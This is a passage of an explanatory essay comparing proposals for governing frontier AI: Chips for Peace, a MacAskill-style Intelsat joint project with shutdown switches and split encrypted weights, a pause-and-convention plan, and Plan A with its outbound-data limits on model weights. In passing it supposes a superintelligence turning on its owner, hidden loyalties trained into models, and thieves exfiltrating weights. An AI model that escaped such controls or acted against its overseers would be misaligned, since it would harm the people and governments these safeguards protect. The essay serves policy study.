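Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, and they come from even fewer suppliers. Belfield notes that each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the falling costs that Toner describes would weaken chip controls over time.

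Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. As Hatz describes it, participating countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and denying essential inputs such as chips to countries that stayed out. Belfield's proposed inspection agency would also promote access and benefit sharing.

O'Keefe modelled his plan on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which also shows how sharing can go wrong. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Similarly, a country that receives chips for a public health service could train a model for its army on them unless someone checks how the chips are used.

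Hatz also reports the criticism that a club of technologically advanced countries would deepen the division between them and everyone else. Countries that suspected the club of protecting its members' lead would have less reason to keep the bargain.

### Sharing income, access or the ability to build

Countries that talk about sharing AI's benefits may mean sharing money, access to models, or the means for others to build their own. These forms of sharing have very different effects on power.

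Sharing income adds little risk of misuse, but it doesn't change who controls AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note by the research institute Forethought (2026), proposes a joint project that would give 10% of its shares to cooperating countries outside it. Half of this would be divided equally among those countries and half in proportion to population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and 150 such countries with a total of 6 billion people qualified, a country of 1 million people would get about $340 million a year, or $340 per person. A country of 200 million would get $2 billion, or $10 per person.

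Payments on this scale could matter a great deal to small countries, but even much larger payments would not let the recipients check how the project used its AI. Shares are somewhat better than gifts because shareholders have a legal claim to the money, though that claim is worth less if the project becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts.

Access to the project's model could help doctors diagnose patients and officials check another country's claims. Because the project would host the model, it could block misuse, but it could also cut off a country in a political dispute. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on someone else's model may have less bargaining power than it did before it had access.

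A country can keep using AI after its supplier cuts off access only if it can build models, or at least run and modify one independently. That ability also creates another place where someone could steal a model, misuse it or lose control of it. Governments could reduce these risks by sharing computing power at a monitored site, or chips that block large training jobs, but whoever controlled the site or the chips would keep some power over the recipient. Sharing income alone will not prevent domination, but relieving poverty may not require giving countries the ability to build AI.

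### A joint project

The Forethought note, by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an international AI project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications system. The United States would found the project with English-speaking allies and countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would ban all frontier AI training outside the project, which would contract the work to one or more companies.

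The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With the nine founders MacAskill suggests, at least five besides the United States would have to agree.

The requirement for other founders to agree is important because the share plan could give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies could buy shares from the 23% left for later investors, but they could not vote. If companies bought all 23% and the votes were divided among the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The treaty would have to fix the American share of votes at 52% to prevent this.

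MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's machines. If possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock the model. These safeguards are a stronger check than a right to be consulted. However, a government that seized data centres on its territory might be able to disable the switches, and a single founder could shut down the project for selfish reasons.

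Other countries would not need to join. In addition to their shares, those that stopped frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would reject it, but he would encourage it to join later.

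The arrangement proposed in the note is temporary. Its members would agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. America's allies might then have to negotiate after the United States had stopped needing their help. Intelsat also began with interim terms, and its members agreed on permanent ones later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that rival satellite systems and fibre-optic cables then took some of Intelsat's business, and that it became a private company in 2001. Intelsat shows that countries can jointly run a strategic technology, but satellites never gave its largest member the means to dominate the others.

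### What middle powers could demand

Countries that can't build the best AI alone could still influence those that can. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies should agree on terms among themselves before approaching the United States. They could offer money, skilled researchers and secure supplies of chips. If the United States refused, they could withhold the machines that make chips, close their markets to its AI products or build a joint rival, as European countries did with the aircraft maker Airbus.

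Control over market access mainly puts pressure on companies, while control over supplies can also put pressure on governments. A company that expects to earn a fifth of its income in Europe has a strong reason to follow European rules. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage may care little about lost sales. Withholding chip-making machines would hurt that government directly, but only while it needed more chips. The United States can also apply this kind of pressure, because the Dutch machines contain American parts and most countries want American chips.

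Some threats would make the world more dangerous. MacAskill mentions that countries could threaten to supply China instead, or even to attack data centres if the United States went ahead alone. Supplying China might speed up the race these countries wanted to stop. The United States would more easily accept demands for inspections, shared control and reliable access, and middle powers could withdraw their cooperation gradually if it broke its promises.

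### A convention at the last moment

MacAskill has also proposed a convention that would meet when an intelligence explosion seemed close, in a plan that Forethought published as another work in progress. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month once a panel of experts decided that AI had crossed a threshold. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on problems it might create, such as how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

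The threshold has to come late enough for politicians to see the need for a treaty, but before one country is so far ahead that it can ignore the others. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to take months or a few years, which would leave time for a meeting. If the explosion took only weeks, the meeting might come too late. A leading country might also refuse to stop if it were only a few weeks ahead.

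A month is also short for such a large agenda. MacAskill answers that governments would do much of the drafting beforehand, could use advanced AI to help them deliberate, and could extend the pause. He accepts that the United States would probably still make the final decisions. It might agree to share some power because a sudden transformation would frighten its leaders and because a convention would give rivals less reason to attack. But once the pause ended, other countries would have no certain way to hold the United States to the treaties.

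### Plan A: public research and secret weights

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, is a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would keep AI development going at a controlled pace. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a verified agreement under which several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret.

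Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained its principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would gain time by preventing an intelligence explosion and would make AI research public. Companies and countries that were behind could then catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked that it did, so there would be no world regulator.

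Governments would also keep progress reversible. The agreement would require countries to destroy the data centres built since it began if it collapsed. Otherwise, the race could resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, because the world would build more chips during the slowdown.

A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would have companies reveal their code, methods and experiments but keep model weights secret. People could use the latest models, and anyone could rent computing power at the research sites to run experiments on them. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte per second, and all of it would go into a public record. At that speed, a thief could copy a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in about eight days, so the limit would protect the weights only if somebody noticed the theft in time.

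Making AI research public would spread power in ways that subscriptions do not. A company would have less reason to rush if competitors could copy its new methods. Independent scientists could test its safety claims, and citizens could see what values it was training into its models, which would make it harder to give a model a hidden loyalty.

But people running secret projects could read the research too. The supplement very roughly estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% under its strictest arrangement for continuing research. The plan accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. That judgement is debatable, because if researchers published a method that needed few chips, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough, and people might use the method to improve open-weight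 models they already had.

The plan spreads power among companies and countries better than it preserves workers' bargaining power. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and most people live partly on a "citizens' dividend" from AI. Kulveit and colleagues' objection applies, since such payments would give the government leverage over its citizens. Public research would help people notice abuses, but stopping those abuses would still require courts and elections.

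Kokotajlo thinks the leading country has more reason to restrain itself with superintelligence than it had with nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal is unlikely to turn on its owner and is of little use against domestic opponents, whereas a superintelligence could turn on its owner or be used against those opponents. Citizens may find this argument persuasive, but a president who wants to defeat his domestic opponents may see the chance to use superintelligence against them as a reason to build it.

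Algorism's *What Plan A cannot verify* points out that in Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring usually works, and the plan fails because regulators defer to companies or leaders convince themselves that a risk is acceptable. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government that believed in superintelligence might take over the AI companies, which would give it the concentrated power that the plan is meant to prevent.

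The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates that even then, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Together, these guesses imply about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### What each side would have to concede

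The proposals differ most on who may build frontier AI, so people who agree that its benefits should be shared can still disagree about nearly everything else.

| Proposal | Who builds | Who uses | What is forbidden | Who enforces | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation buffers | Today's developers | Defenders first, others later | Publishing dangerous capabilities too early | Developers or governments | Defences are not ready in time |
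| Early access in 2026 | Private companies | Chosen defenders; the public gets a limited version | Public use of the strongest cyber features | The developer | It chooses badly, or an open model catches up |
| Chips for Peace | Regulated developers in member states | People in countries that share the benefits | Unregulated frontier development | Members, partly by withholding chips | Excluded countries make their own chips |
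| Intelsat for AGI | Companies hired by a joint project | Members; others get restricted access | Frontier training outside the project | Members, through trade and supplies | The United States takes over the project |
| MacAskill's convention | Today's developers, after a pause | Depends on the treaties | Frontier development for one month | Participating governments | It meets too late, or the leader ignores it |
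| Plan A | Several companies in several countries | The public, without the weights | Secret frontier research and very rapid progress | National regulators that check one another | Regulators approve unsafe AI, or a secret project catches up |

Adaptation buffers would require supporters of open release to accept delays, and supporters of nonproliferation to accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread. With early access for defenders, people who distrust AI companies would have to let those companies hold stronger models than the public has. Zuckerberg has already accepted something similar by offering the government early versions of new models. Supporters of a ban would give up more than these groups, because companies could keep building better AI throughout.

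Under Chips for Peace, supporters of wide distribution would have to accept that some countries can't buy advanced chips. Those who want only a few trusted holders of advanced AI would have to accept sharing its benefits with countries that have little power to demand them. Supporters of a ban would have to settle for regulated development, though they could press for rules strict enough to stop the most dangerous training.

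Intelsat for AGI would be the hardest proposal for supporters of distribution to accept, since it would make independent frontier development illegal. The United States would have to give its allies switches that could stop its most important machines. Supporters of a ban would get a single project that could slow down at dangerous moments, but the project would aim to build superintelligence. MacAskill also proposes funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

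The convention requires smaller concessions at first. The leading country would risk a month of its lead, and supporters of a ban would have to let development continue until it reached the threshold. Later concessions by supporters of concentration and supporters of distribution would depend on the treaties.

Plan A would require leading companies to give up their trade secrets and supporters of open models to stop publishing frontier weights. Supporters of a ban would have to accept continued development, but the plan would let governments extend the pause indefinitely if nobody had solved the control problem. This provision is close to the scientific condition in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement also requires strong public support, so its signatories would have reason to demand a public vote before governments ended the pause.
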